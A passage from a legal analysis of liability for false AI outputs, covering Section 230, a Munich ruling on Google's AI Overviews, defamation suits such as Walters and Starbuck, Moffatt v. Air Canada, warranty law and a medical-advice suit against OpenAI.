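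Congress could settle the matter. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because users sometimes cause the harm and small companies might decide the legal risk is too great. By February 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills to repeal or change the statute, according to KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026). Any that have not passed will lapse in January 2027.

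Supporters of a bill excluding AI from Section 230 protection can say that it only confirms existing law. Henderson and colleagues note that introducing such a bill also suggests that existing law might protect AI.

### Advertising and promises

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that another person provided, but a slogan such as "answers you can trust" is the vendor's own statement. A customer who sues because the slogan was deceptive does not need to show that the vendor authored any particular output.

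Massachusetts used similar reasoning against Meta in 2026, and the state's highest court ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not block claims that the company had misled consumers about Instagram's safety. Eric Goldman's blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the court for reinterpreting the statute from scratch after more than a thousand earlier decisions. But the post mostly objects to how the court read the words "treated as the publisher", and it is hard to see who other than Meta could have provided Meta's statements about its own product.

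Section 230 can still bar some false advertising claims. A California federal judge held that it barred a lawsuit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while allowing fraudulent apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge dismissed the suit, but the plaintiffs may amend their complaint. One way to reconcile the cases is to ask what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. The claim concerns the company's own speech if it could have stopped making the statement, but if it would have had to remove other people's content, a court may decide that the claim treats it as the publisher of that content. An AI vendor could usually correct a false accuracy figure without changing anyone else's content.

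Promises raise a related issue. In the main case, *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the plaintiff was in much the same position as the applicant. Her former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and she asked Yahoo to take them down. A Yahoo employee said she would personally make sure the responsible department dealt with them. Nothing happened for about two months, and Barnes sued.

The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo had been careless in carrying out the removal, because deciding whether to remove a post is what publishers do. But it allowed a claim based on the employee's promise, because Yahoo took on that duty by making the promise and would have owed it whether or not it was a publisher. The promise had to be clear and specific enough to show that Yahoo intended to be bound, so a general policy of removing harmful material would not be enough.

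In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the same distinction to a company's terms of service. Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements said that Meta had promised in its terms to act against such content. The court let their contract claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred their other claims, including negligence, because these would have required Meta to police what third parties posted.

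A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the company made a promise, and many vendors' language is too vague to count as one. In *Bouck*, the judge found that Meta's terms described fighting fraud "only in aspirational terms" and never committed the company to concrete steps. A court would probably treat OpenAI's statement that it is constantly working to improve accuracy the same way. LexisNexis's assurance that all linked citations are hallucination-free is far more definite, but it was made to customers, so it would not help a person whom the output described.

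A vendor is more likely to make a *Barnes* promise when it answers a complaint. If the applicant complains about the false conviction and a support worker replies "we will stop this from appearing by Friday", the vendor has made a specific promise to the person described. It could be liable for breaking that promise even if Section 230 protected the original answer.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

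European law also distinguishes between companies that provide information and those that merely carry it, but the consequences differ. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for material it stores for users, as long as it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. In the United States, Section 230 protects a host even after a complaint.

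On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court refused to give Google this protection for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns two Munich publishers. In January 2026, a search combining one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It falsely linked the publishers to disreputable companies and subscription traps, then gave readers advice on protecting themselves. Its first cited source was a law firm's article about a different company.

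The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on February 10 still produced similar accusations. On February 24, Google asked for more information. By the time the court heard the case in April, the overviews had changed, and some included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

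German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another person's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. Traditional search engines belong to the second group. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, they need to act only once they learn of an obvious violation. The Munich court put Google in the first group and treated the overviews as Google's own content.

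It gave several reasons. The overviews began with "Yes" and presented the results in their own words and in an order found on none of the linked pages. Above all, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. The publishers could not sue the linked websites for things those websites never said, so a rule that protected Google would have left a gap in the law. Volokh had made the same point about Section 230.

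Google relied on the special treatment that courts give search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The court answered that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so AI summaries are convenient but not necessary. The court also thought that Google could check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone. Checking the enormous number of summaries that Google generates would be harder than checking one, but the court noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI search impossible.

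Google could not use the hosting protection in the Digital Services Act because it had done more than store other people's information. The court pointed out that, even if the protection had applied, the Act would have left national courts free to order a company to stop an infringement. A protected host can therefore still face an injunction in Germany, and the protection matters more when a claimant wants compensation.

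The court went further than *Roommates.com* seems to. Google argued that some of the complaints about poor service came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had made the allegations its own by reformulating them, and that anonymous reviews did not prove them true. Under this approach, a vendor may be responsible even for a faithful summary of a false source. An American court would be more likely to ask whether the summary added anything that made the statement unlawful.

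### The argument that users know to check

Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The Munich court accepted that this might be true but rejected the defence. Speakers are usually liable for a false statement even if a reader could have discovered the error. German press law protects people from false headlines, even when the article inside gives a fuller account, because many readers look only at the front page. An overview likewise contains a complete statement that readers can understand without opening anything else.

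The court added that the overviews contained no indication that they might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check. A warning in a footer might answer this point, but it would not answer the court's first point, which applies to any statement that further research could disprove. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if users had to treat every overview as unreliable and read all the links themselves. The same could be said of most products whose vendors advertise quick answers and advise users to verify them.

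In *Walters*, by contrast, the judge counted the user's ability to verify the output in OpenAI's favour. The facts partly explain the difference, since Riehl had unusually good reasons for doubt, while the Munich court considered an average person using a search engine. But the courts also disagreed on principle. The Munich judges, more persuasively, treated checking as something readers may do after a speaker has already made a claim.

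### What Google must do, and the Hamburg order

The injunction prohibits Google from repeating eight kinds of statement about one publisher and seven about the other, as they appeared in the overviews. Each violation is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months for the company's managers. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. It granted the injunction even though Google's system had stopped showing the original text, because Google had given no binding undertaking and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again.

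The publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. They had not proved it false, and the court did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The second was the claim that they sold subscriptions in a disreputable way. This claim appeared in neither overview, and at most, readers might have inferred it. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

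The decision is preliminary relief from a lower court, and Google said it would appeal, according to UTS. Other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a Frankfurt decision from September 2025 and a Hamm decision from May 2026, both based on competition law. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false, as PPC Land explains. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may consider responsibility for AI output before the Munich case reaches it.

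A Hamburg court had already issued an injunction in September 2025 over a false claim that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made about how a German campaign group was funded. Like the Munich court, it applied the law that protects the reputation of people and organisations, and it held the company responsible for what its system had written. This was easier to decide in Hamburg because Grok had replied in a public post under its own name on X, which was clearly not a list of other people's web pages. The Munich court had to explain why an answer surrounded by links, on a search engine that earlier decisions protected, was also the search company's own statement.

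The hypothetical applicant could benefit from the Munich reasoning, especially since a German injunction of this kind does not require proof that the vendor was at fault. But an order to stop repeating the false claim of a conviction would not compensate the applicant for a lost job. To obtain damages under general German tort law, the applicant would have to show that the vendor acted intentionally or carelessly.

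## Carelessness, knowledge and notice in defamation cases

No OpenAI employee wrote the false accusation against Mark Walters, and nobody at the company read it before Riehl did. American defamation law still required Walters to show that OpenAI was at fault. A plaintiff in this position has to look for fault in what people at the company decided before and after the model produced the accusation.

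In the hypothetical case, the vendor could have been careless in several ways. Its engineers may have trained the model to guess instead of declining to answer. Its managers may have released the product without testing how often it invents criminal records. Its designers may have presented the conviction as confidently as a well-sourced fact, with only a standard footer below it. After release, the vendor may have failed to monitor for false accusations or ignored a complaint from an earlier applicant. The plaintiff would need internal test results to prove some of these failures and support emails to prove others. Walters focused on the decision to release ChatGPT at all.

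### The fault ruling in *Walters*

On negligence, Judge Cason asked what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, given the skill and experience normal in its profession. According to the passages Goldman quotes, she found that Walters had "identified no evidence" of what those procedures were or that OpenAI had failed to follow them.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that Walters had found no case holding a publisher negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Under his theory, she said, OpenAI "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for every error, however careful it had been. She called that strict liability, which *Gertz* rules out.

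This is a good answer to the argument Walters made, but it doesn't settle every claim about releasing a model. A carmaker isn't careless just because it knows some of its cars will crash, but it may be careless if it sells a car with much worse brakes than it could have fitted. Releasing a particular model could likewise be negligent if it fabricated far more often than feasible alternatives, or if the vendor sold it for a task it had failed in the vendor's own tests. Both theories require evidence about the model in question, and neither would make every language model unlawful.

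The judge also held that Walters was a public figure, partly because his radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, so Walters had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, and described its efforts to avoid errors and warn users as "industry-leading". Walters called no expert to answer this.

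The judge counted the warnings in OpenAI's favor twice, first in deciding what the output meant and then as evidence of care. But a warning is a useful precaution only if it changes what readers believe or do. Most of the experiments on general warnings found little effect, and a future plaintiff could call an expert to testify to that. A warning also shows that the vendor knew its product could produce false statements about people.

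Goldman objects that OpenAI, as "the big dog", essentially sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. Georgia law makes this worry more serious because, under a decision OpenAI relied on in its motion, the negligence standard is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself", whereas trade custom is not conclusive in ordinary negligence cases.

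Even so, a plaintiff may find better practice elsewhere in the industry, or within the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than its o4-mini on one set of factual questions because it declined to answer more often. A vendor would have difficulty calling a precaution unrealistic if it had already built it into another product. But Goldman warns that it will be expensive to litigate which companies form the industry and which new methods they should have adopted.

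### Borrowing from product liability and agency law

Musser and colleagues thought both sides in *Walters* asked for too much. OpenAI's position would have protected nearly every AI output, while Walters's would have made it negligent to deploy any model that might hallucinate. They wanted courts to keep the fault requirement, partly because the public has its own First Amendment interest in using these tools, but to adapt where they look for fault to the technology.

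Musser and colleagues would borrow the design-defect test from product liability for decisions made before release. The plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product safer and was technically feasible and marketable at the time. Industry custom matters too, but a plaintiff can point to specific measures, such as a training method that competitors had already adopted. They acknowledge that this may require expert witnesses and make some lawsuits more expensive.

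An alternative would be a model that declines to answer more often. Under the scoring rule described by Kalai and colleagues, if a vendor treated a false criminal accusation as 19 times as bad as a correct answer was good, its model would make an accusation only when at least 95% confident. A jury deciding whether the vendor was careless would, in effect, be judging its choice of penalty. The rule is reliable only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a high threshold would also suppress some true answers that employers had good reason to want.

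The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have prevented the output, which is difficult when the same prompt can produce different answers, as Riehl's prompts did the next day. In the *HalluHard* test, web search cut one model's average fabrication rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. If search caused no new fabrications, it prevented 49.7% of the original ones. A plaintiff relying on that figure alone would narrowly fail to show that search would more likely than not have prevented the fabrication in their case. Courts need not apply the figure so mechanically, but even a large improvement in safety may not prove that the alternative would have prevented a particular false statement.

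Musser and colleagues apply agency law to decisions made after release. Agency law can make an employer liable for supervising an employee carelessly, and Microsoft has compared language models to enthusiastic, knowledgeable employees who lack judgement. A vendor can supervise its model by changing the instructions it receives, filtering its outputs and removing users who abuse it. The important questions are how much control the vendor had and whether it failed to use it. Control would be harder to show if a user had deliberately evaded the filters.

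Musser and colleagues doubted that OpenAI could have prevented the particular outputs about Walters, and asked the court to consider whether he had identified any design decision that would have prevented them. They did not argue that he should win under either approach.

### General knowledge of errors and actual malice

Actual malice requires at least a high degree of awareness that the statement is probably false, and knowing that a product sometimes fabricates information does not normally meet this test. For example, a vendor that knows 10% of its product's factual statements are false, but knows nothing else about a particular statement, has reason to think that statement is 90% likely to be true.

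A model's average error rate can be low even when most of its statements in one category are false. For example, a vendor's tests might show that, without web search, most of the convictions its model attributes to little-known people do not exist. The vendor would then have reason to think the next such conviction was probably false too, even if nobody had complained about it. This would be a stronger argument for actual malice than the one in *Walters*, but the evidence would probably be in the vendor's own files.

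Musser and colleagues give a related example of a developer who deliberately trains a model on posts from 4chan, a forum known for incendiary falsehoods about prominent politicians. They think a court could infer actual malice towards those politicians if the developer knows the data contains many damaging falsehoods about them.

OpenAI argued for a much stricter rule, under which Walters had to identify an employee who drafted the output, reviewed it or knew about it when ChatGPT produced it. Since chatbots answer without an employee's involvement, public figures could almost never win under that rule. The argument draws on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required actual malice to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. The newspaper had earlier stories in its files that contradicted an advertisement, but the employees who approved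 the ad did not know about them. Musser and colleagues would treat the people who design or monitor a model as responsible for its outputs, which would keep *Sullivan*'s requirement without making it impossible to meet.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, has a stronger argument about what Google knew, because he says he complained repeatedly. In December 2023 he discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day. He posted again in February 2024, the month Google combined Bard with Gemini, its newer AI product. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried unsuccessfully to help him and had resigned.

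Starbuck's letters reached Google's legal department around July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17, after both letters had arrived. The outputs falsely accuse him of serious crimes, including sexual offences, and invent criminal convictions. Google does not contend that any of them are true. He is asking for $15 million, according to TechYes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*.

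On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let all of *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* go forward (Adams, 2026). The judge accepted the complaint's factual allegations as true for the motion, as judges must at this stage. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI itself. One output put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Another described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these outputs while arguing that the same system constantly invented things about him. The judge thought it possible that the system tracked its users and had information about its own design,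 and refused to disregard either statement before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the judge called the bias theory "sensational".

Volokh called these supposed admissions "red herrings" on The Volokh Conspiracy when Starbuck filed the case. He is probably right. A chatbot can invent a precise number of users as easily as it invents a court and the length of a criminal sentence, and there is no obvious reason its output would be accurate about what Google's engineers intended. Google's usage records and its employees' testimony would be much better evidence.

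Google also argued that its warnings ruled out both reasonable belief in the outputs and actual malice. Starbuck's complaint mentioned no warning, and the judge refused to consider the warning text Google offered. Without evidence, the court could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. A vendor that relies on a disclaimer in a footer may therefore have to prove who saw it.

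A federal judge in Chicago took a similar approach in September in *Keene v. Google*, which concerns false statements in AI Overviews about the author and former FBI informant James Keene. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Keene's lawyer ran test searches and saw no disclaimer, so the judge treated whether one appeared as a factual dispute to resolve later. The judge also thought that someone doing a basic Google search "is seeking factual information, not AI work product", unlike Riehl, who chose to use a chatbot and saw several signs that its answers were false. This supports the view that AI summaries in search results are more likely than chatbot answers to count as statements of fact.

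The Delaware judge also distinguished *Walters* on marketing and knowledge. Walters tried to prove actual malice by arguing that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output about him would probably be false. Starbuck alleges deliberate design and specific complaints, which relate more directly to what Google's employees knew about him.

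Marketing is weak evidence of actual malice. A slogan such as "answers you can trust" may show that the vendor expected users to rely on its product, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company doubted a particular statement. Marketing is more useful in a negligence claim, because a vendor that encourages employers to research applicants with its product can foresee that false answers will keep some applicants from being hired.

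Google argued that the complaint had to describe the letters to its legal department in more detail, though Google had not attached them to its own motion. It also argued that notice to lawyers was not notice to the engineers responsible for the outputs. The judge thought the letters might have identified the same 22 false statements and reached people who could have acted but did nothing, and that it was too early to say that the legal department played no part in policing Google's AI.

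Starbuck has not yet proved any of this. He will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google acted with actual malice. He must also show that someone else received the statements, and his lawyer acknowledged that two people who approached Starbuck about the statements may be difficult to identify. Google says that Starbuck induced the false answers by misusing developer tools and that he has not disclosed his prompts.

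An early win for the plaintiff may have little bearing on the outcome. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes how Judge Cason let *Walters* continue in January 2024. She ruled for OpenAI 16 months later, once the court had evidence. No later ruling in *Starbuck* appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### How a complaint changes what the vendor knows

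A footer warning of errors shows that a vendor knows they happen, but the vendor can learn from a complaint that a specific statement about someone is false. If the product repeats that statement a month later, the vendor can no longer claim it had no reason to doubt the statement. Volokh gave no weight to the chatbot's admissions in Starbuck's case, but he thought that continuing to publish the falsehoods after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them might be enough to show actual malice.

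Musser and colleagues compare this to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a newspaper did not listen to tapes that could have undermined the story it planned to print. The U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth, unlike a mere failure to investigate, can show actual malice. They would apply the same reasoning to a vendor that receives credible notice of a false output and could filter it but does nothing.

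Keene's case comes close to this example, if his allegations are true. He says he reported the errors three times in 2025, beginning in late May, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. In his amended complaint, he alleges that an overview still falsely reported on June 15, 2026, that he was serving a life sentence (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). The judge treated him as a limited-purpose public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. An apology makes it hard for Google to argue that it still believed the statement, though it might argue that it tried and failed to fix the problem.

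It is less clear which outputs one complaint covers. The false claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol appears four times within two weeks among his 22 outputs. If his letters mentioned that claim, Google had notice of all four repetitions. Other outputs accuse him of a new, made-up crime, and Google can argue that nobody could have warned it about an accusation that did not yet exist. But a vendor that knows its product has generated several false criminal accusations against one man has good reason to doubt the next one, and at some point it has notice of a problem with everything the product generates about his criminal record.

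Small differences in wording can matter too. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes claims by Sergii Grybniak against Google and xAI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud over a cryptocurrency offering, and a court found that he had failed to register it. No court found fraud, and he settled without admitting any. The chatbots' outputs falsely stated that federal courts had found fraud, and he alleges that this continued after he notified both companies of the error. A complaint to the companies that only said "the fraud claim is false" might not have alerted anyone to the difference between an accusation and a finding.

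Vendors cannot believe every complaint, because some people will object to true statements about themselves. But a vendor can check whether it has a source for the accusation in the output. If its staff can find none, or if the linked page does not support the accusation, the vendor already has good reason to stop the output.

A vendor should not benefit from making itself hard to reach. In the Munich case, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address the publishers had used. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes a report that Google's response was inadequate. An American court could treat a badly run complaints system as evidence of negligence, but actual malice would still depend on what the responsible people knew or deliberately avoided learning. A reply that promises a correction may create a separate duty.

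Public figures have the most to gain from proof of notice because they must prove actual malice, and they are also more likely to learn of AI output about them. The hypothetical applicant needs to prove only negligence but may never find out about the chatbot's answer. If ten other people had already reported that the chatbot invented fraud convictions, the applicant could still cite their complaints to argue that the vendor should have changed the product, although the vendor could not have learned from them that the applicant's supposed conviction was false.

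### What a vendor can correct

The simplest correction is to block answers about a person by name, but this also blocks true statements and answers about other people with the same name. Musser and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI appears to have placed filters on several individuals' names.

A narrower filter targets the false claim. After Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been convicted of bribery, OpenAI began filtering out that claim. A filter that looks for exact words would miss paraphrases, so the vendor might need another model to compare the meaning of each answer with a list of known falsehoods. That model could make mistakes too. In Grybniak's case, it would have to block statements that a court had found fraud while allowing accurate statements that a regulator had alleged it.

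Retraining changes the model itself, but it gives the person described less certainty than a filter outside the model does. A developer can train a model to decline more questions about criminal records, or add accurate information to its training data. Neither guarantees that the model will never repeat a particular falsehood, and a later version may bring the problem back. A filter can stay in place when the vendor replaces the model, as long as someone remembers to keep it.

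A product that searches the web can also check whether the cited page supports an accusation before showing it, and show only the links if it finds no support. This would be most useful for claims like Keene's, because the Wikipedia page that Google cited did not contain the false statements. The check would not catch a false accusation that appears on the cited page.

None of these measures reaches people who have already read the answer. A vendor that keeps conversations could in principle search them and notify users who received the accusation, but this would mean reading private conversations and might spread the accusation further. The employer in the hypothetical case would still benefit from learning about the error before filling the job.

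Google argued in *Starbuck* that the complaint should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. The judge found no authority for requiring this so early in the case. The question will matter later, because a company that tried a filter that failed is in a very different position from one that never tried. For the same reason, Walters lost more than punitive damages by not requesting a retraction. A request would have given OpenAI a chance to act, and if it had not, he could have used its inaction as evidence.

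### The cases with lost business

Wolf River Electric may provide a better test of negligence than *Walters* or *Starbuck*, because the company alleges that it lost customers and has a good argument that it is a private plaintiff. Minnesota's attorney general had sued several other solar companies, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025). Wolf River's complaint alleges that Google's AI wrongly listed it among the companies sued and that none of the linked pages supported the claim. Reason identifies four of Wolf River's officers as plaintiffs too. Google removed the case to federal court, but it has since returned to Minnesota state court.

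If the allegations are right, Wolf River can argue that Google could have checked whether the pages it cited mentioned a lawsuit against the company. Wolf River would still need an expert to show that such a check was practical for a search engine of Google's size and would have caught this error. Google could reply that automated checks also remove accurate answers. Unlike the argument in *Walters*, this dispute would concern a particular precaution, and a jury could weigh its drawbacks against the business Wolf River lost.

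Two earlier disputes are unlikely to clarify what counts as fault. Starbuck also sued Meta over its AI's false claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to TechYes. The technologist whom Bing had confused with a convicted man sued in *Battle v. Microsoft*, but the court sent the parties to arbitration, which is usually private.

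Canadian law offers a different route to liability. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert in December 2025 because of the overview and later apologised. Unlike Walters, he can therefore point to a reader who believed the output and acted on it.

MacIsaac also has less to prove about fault. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a defamation plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was careless. The plaintiff must show that the words were defamatory, referred to the plaintiff and reached someone else. The defendant must then establish a defence. The decision also created a defence of responsible communication for publishers who tried diligently to verify a statement on a matter of public interest. Google might find this defence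 difficult to use if its system published the accusation without any attempt, human or automated, to verify it.

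## Claims by users who relied on a false answer

If the employer in the hypothetical case sues over losing a good candidate, the vendor's words matter more directly than in a defamation case, because the vendor addressed both the slogan and the footer to the claimant. The employer will argue that the vendor used the slogan to invite it to rely on the answer, and the vendor will reply that it told the employer in the footer to check first.

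The two main claims are negligent misrepresentation, for careless statements, and breach of express warranty, for broken promises. The best-known decision on a chatbot's false advice involved a negligent misrepresentation claim against an airline.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, which correctly stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

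Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. Without a lawyer, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation and lists five elements. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading representation, and made it negligently. Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the representation and a resulting loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all five.

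The duty came from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

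Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on another page of its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore does not settle whether a properly drafted disclaimer would have worked.

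Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. (He made two addition errors of $10 each, both at Moffatt's expense. His own figures for the fares and taxes give damages of $670.88.)

The Air Canada decision binds no court. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

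Air Canada was also a deployer, answering a customer's question about its own refund policy. It wrote the policy and could easily have checked the answer. The vendor of a general chatbot doesn't have that kind of knowledge about a stranger's criminal record. *Moffatt* is most useful against companies whose chatbots misdescribe the companies' own products or services.

### Negligent misrepresentation by a vendor

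American courts require similar elements, but many recognise a narrower duty when the claimant has lost only money. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts follow, the defendant must have supplied false information in the course of its business to guide others in their business transactions. An employer researching an applicant has a good argument that it was using the information for a business transaction, but someone planning a holiday may not.

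A paying subscriber's claim can still fail because the provider owed the subscriber no duty of care. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), an investor sued over a report on an online news service that had not made clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York City court dismissed the claim because his relationship with the service was no closer than a reader's with a newspaper. A chatbot user has a better argument for a duty, since the system writes an answer to that user's question, often using facts the user supplied. But the vendor serves millions of people and does not know what most of them will do with its answers.

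The employer must also decide whether to sue over the output or the advertising. If it sues over the output, the false statement is that the applicant was convicted of fraud, and the vendor's accuracy claims are evidence that the vendor wanted users to rely on its answers and that relying on them was reasonable. If it sues over the advertising, the accuracy claim is itself the alleged misrepresentation. "Answers you can trust" may be puffery, but a false accuracy figure would be a much stronger basis for a claim.

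An employer that sues over the output must prove carelessness with evidence about how the vendor designed or tested the model, which leads to the same expensive dispute as in defamation. If it sues over the advertising instead, it may only need to show that the vendor published a figure without a proper test to support it, however good the model was.

Disclaimers matter most to whether the user's reliance was justified. A person can usually trust a statement without investigating it, unless there is an obvious reason to doubt it. The footer gave the employer a reason to check, the stakes were high, and a search of court records would have been cheap. If the vendor's terms also prohibited using outputs for employment decisions, as OpenAI's do, the employer's reliance would be even harder to justify. If the vendor had warned beside the answer that it had found no source for the conviction,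 the claim would probably fail.

The experiments on general warnings help the employer only a little. They make it more believable that the employer relied on the answer despite the footer, as many people would, but a court can find reliance unreasonable even when it is common. The employer would also struggle to calculate its loss, whereas Moffatt could subtract one fare from another.

### Express warranties and the limits on disclaiming them

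A buyer can win an express warranty claim without proving that the seller was careless. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller creates a warranty by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A description, sample or model can also create one. The buyer must show that the goods did not match the warranty and that this caused a loss. Courts disagree about how much the buyer must have relied on the statement, but a buyer who never saw it will usually have difficulty winning.

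The wording of an accuracy claim determines how a buyer can prove a breach. LexisNexis's assurance that all its linked citations were hallucination-free would be false if a single linked case did not exist. NexLaw's "99.9% citation match rate" allows one bad citation in a thousand, so one error would not prove a breach. Suppose a law firm checks 500 citations and finds four bad ones. If the advertised rate were right and errors were independent, the chance of finding at least four would be about 0.2%. That would be strong evidence of a breach, though the firm would still have to show that the bad citations caused it a loss.

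A seller cannot easily take back an express warranty in the small print. Under the Code, courts read the promise and the disclaimer together where that is reasonable, and otherwise ignore the disclaimer. A promise that linked citations are real is compatible with a warning that the rest of the answer may be wrong, but it conflicts with a clause saying the vendor does not promise that any citation exists.

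If a vendor and a buyer sign a negotiated contract that they intend as their complete agreement, the buyer may be unable to rely on earlier promises in the vendor's advertising. A law firm that wants to hold a vendor to an accuracy figure should therefore have that figure written into the contract.

Implied warranties, which the law adds to a sale without any promise by the seller, are easier to disclaim than express ones. A vendor can do so by selling the product "as is", for example. It can also cap damages, but courts presume that a clause excluding compensation for physical injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Consumers cannot waive some rights by contract, including those under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act.

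The Uniform Commercial Code's warranty rules may not apply to chatbots. They cover goods, which the Code defines as movable things, but a chatbot user normally gets access to a system on someone else's computers. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, partly because it came on a physical medium. Hosted software looks more like a service, and a free chatbot may not involve a sale at all. This doubt is less serious for express promises than for implied warranties, because a customer may be able to enforce an express promise under ordinary contract law.

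The EU has largely avoided this problem for consumers. Its 2019 Digital Content Directive covers both digital content and digital services, including many that people get in exchange for personal data. A trader's advertising helps determine the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, and the trader generally cannot use its terms to exclude the consumer's rights under the directive.

### *Winters v. OpenAI*

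In July 2026, Scott Winters, a pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used through ChatGPT, gave him false medical advice for months. He had been having dizzy spells. According to the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in his recliner, and said his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. On July 13, 2025, he nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. The complaint says his doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement and rejected ChatGPT's diagnosis.

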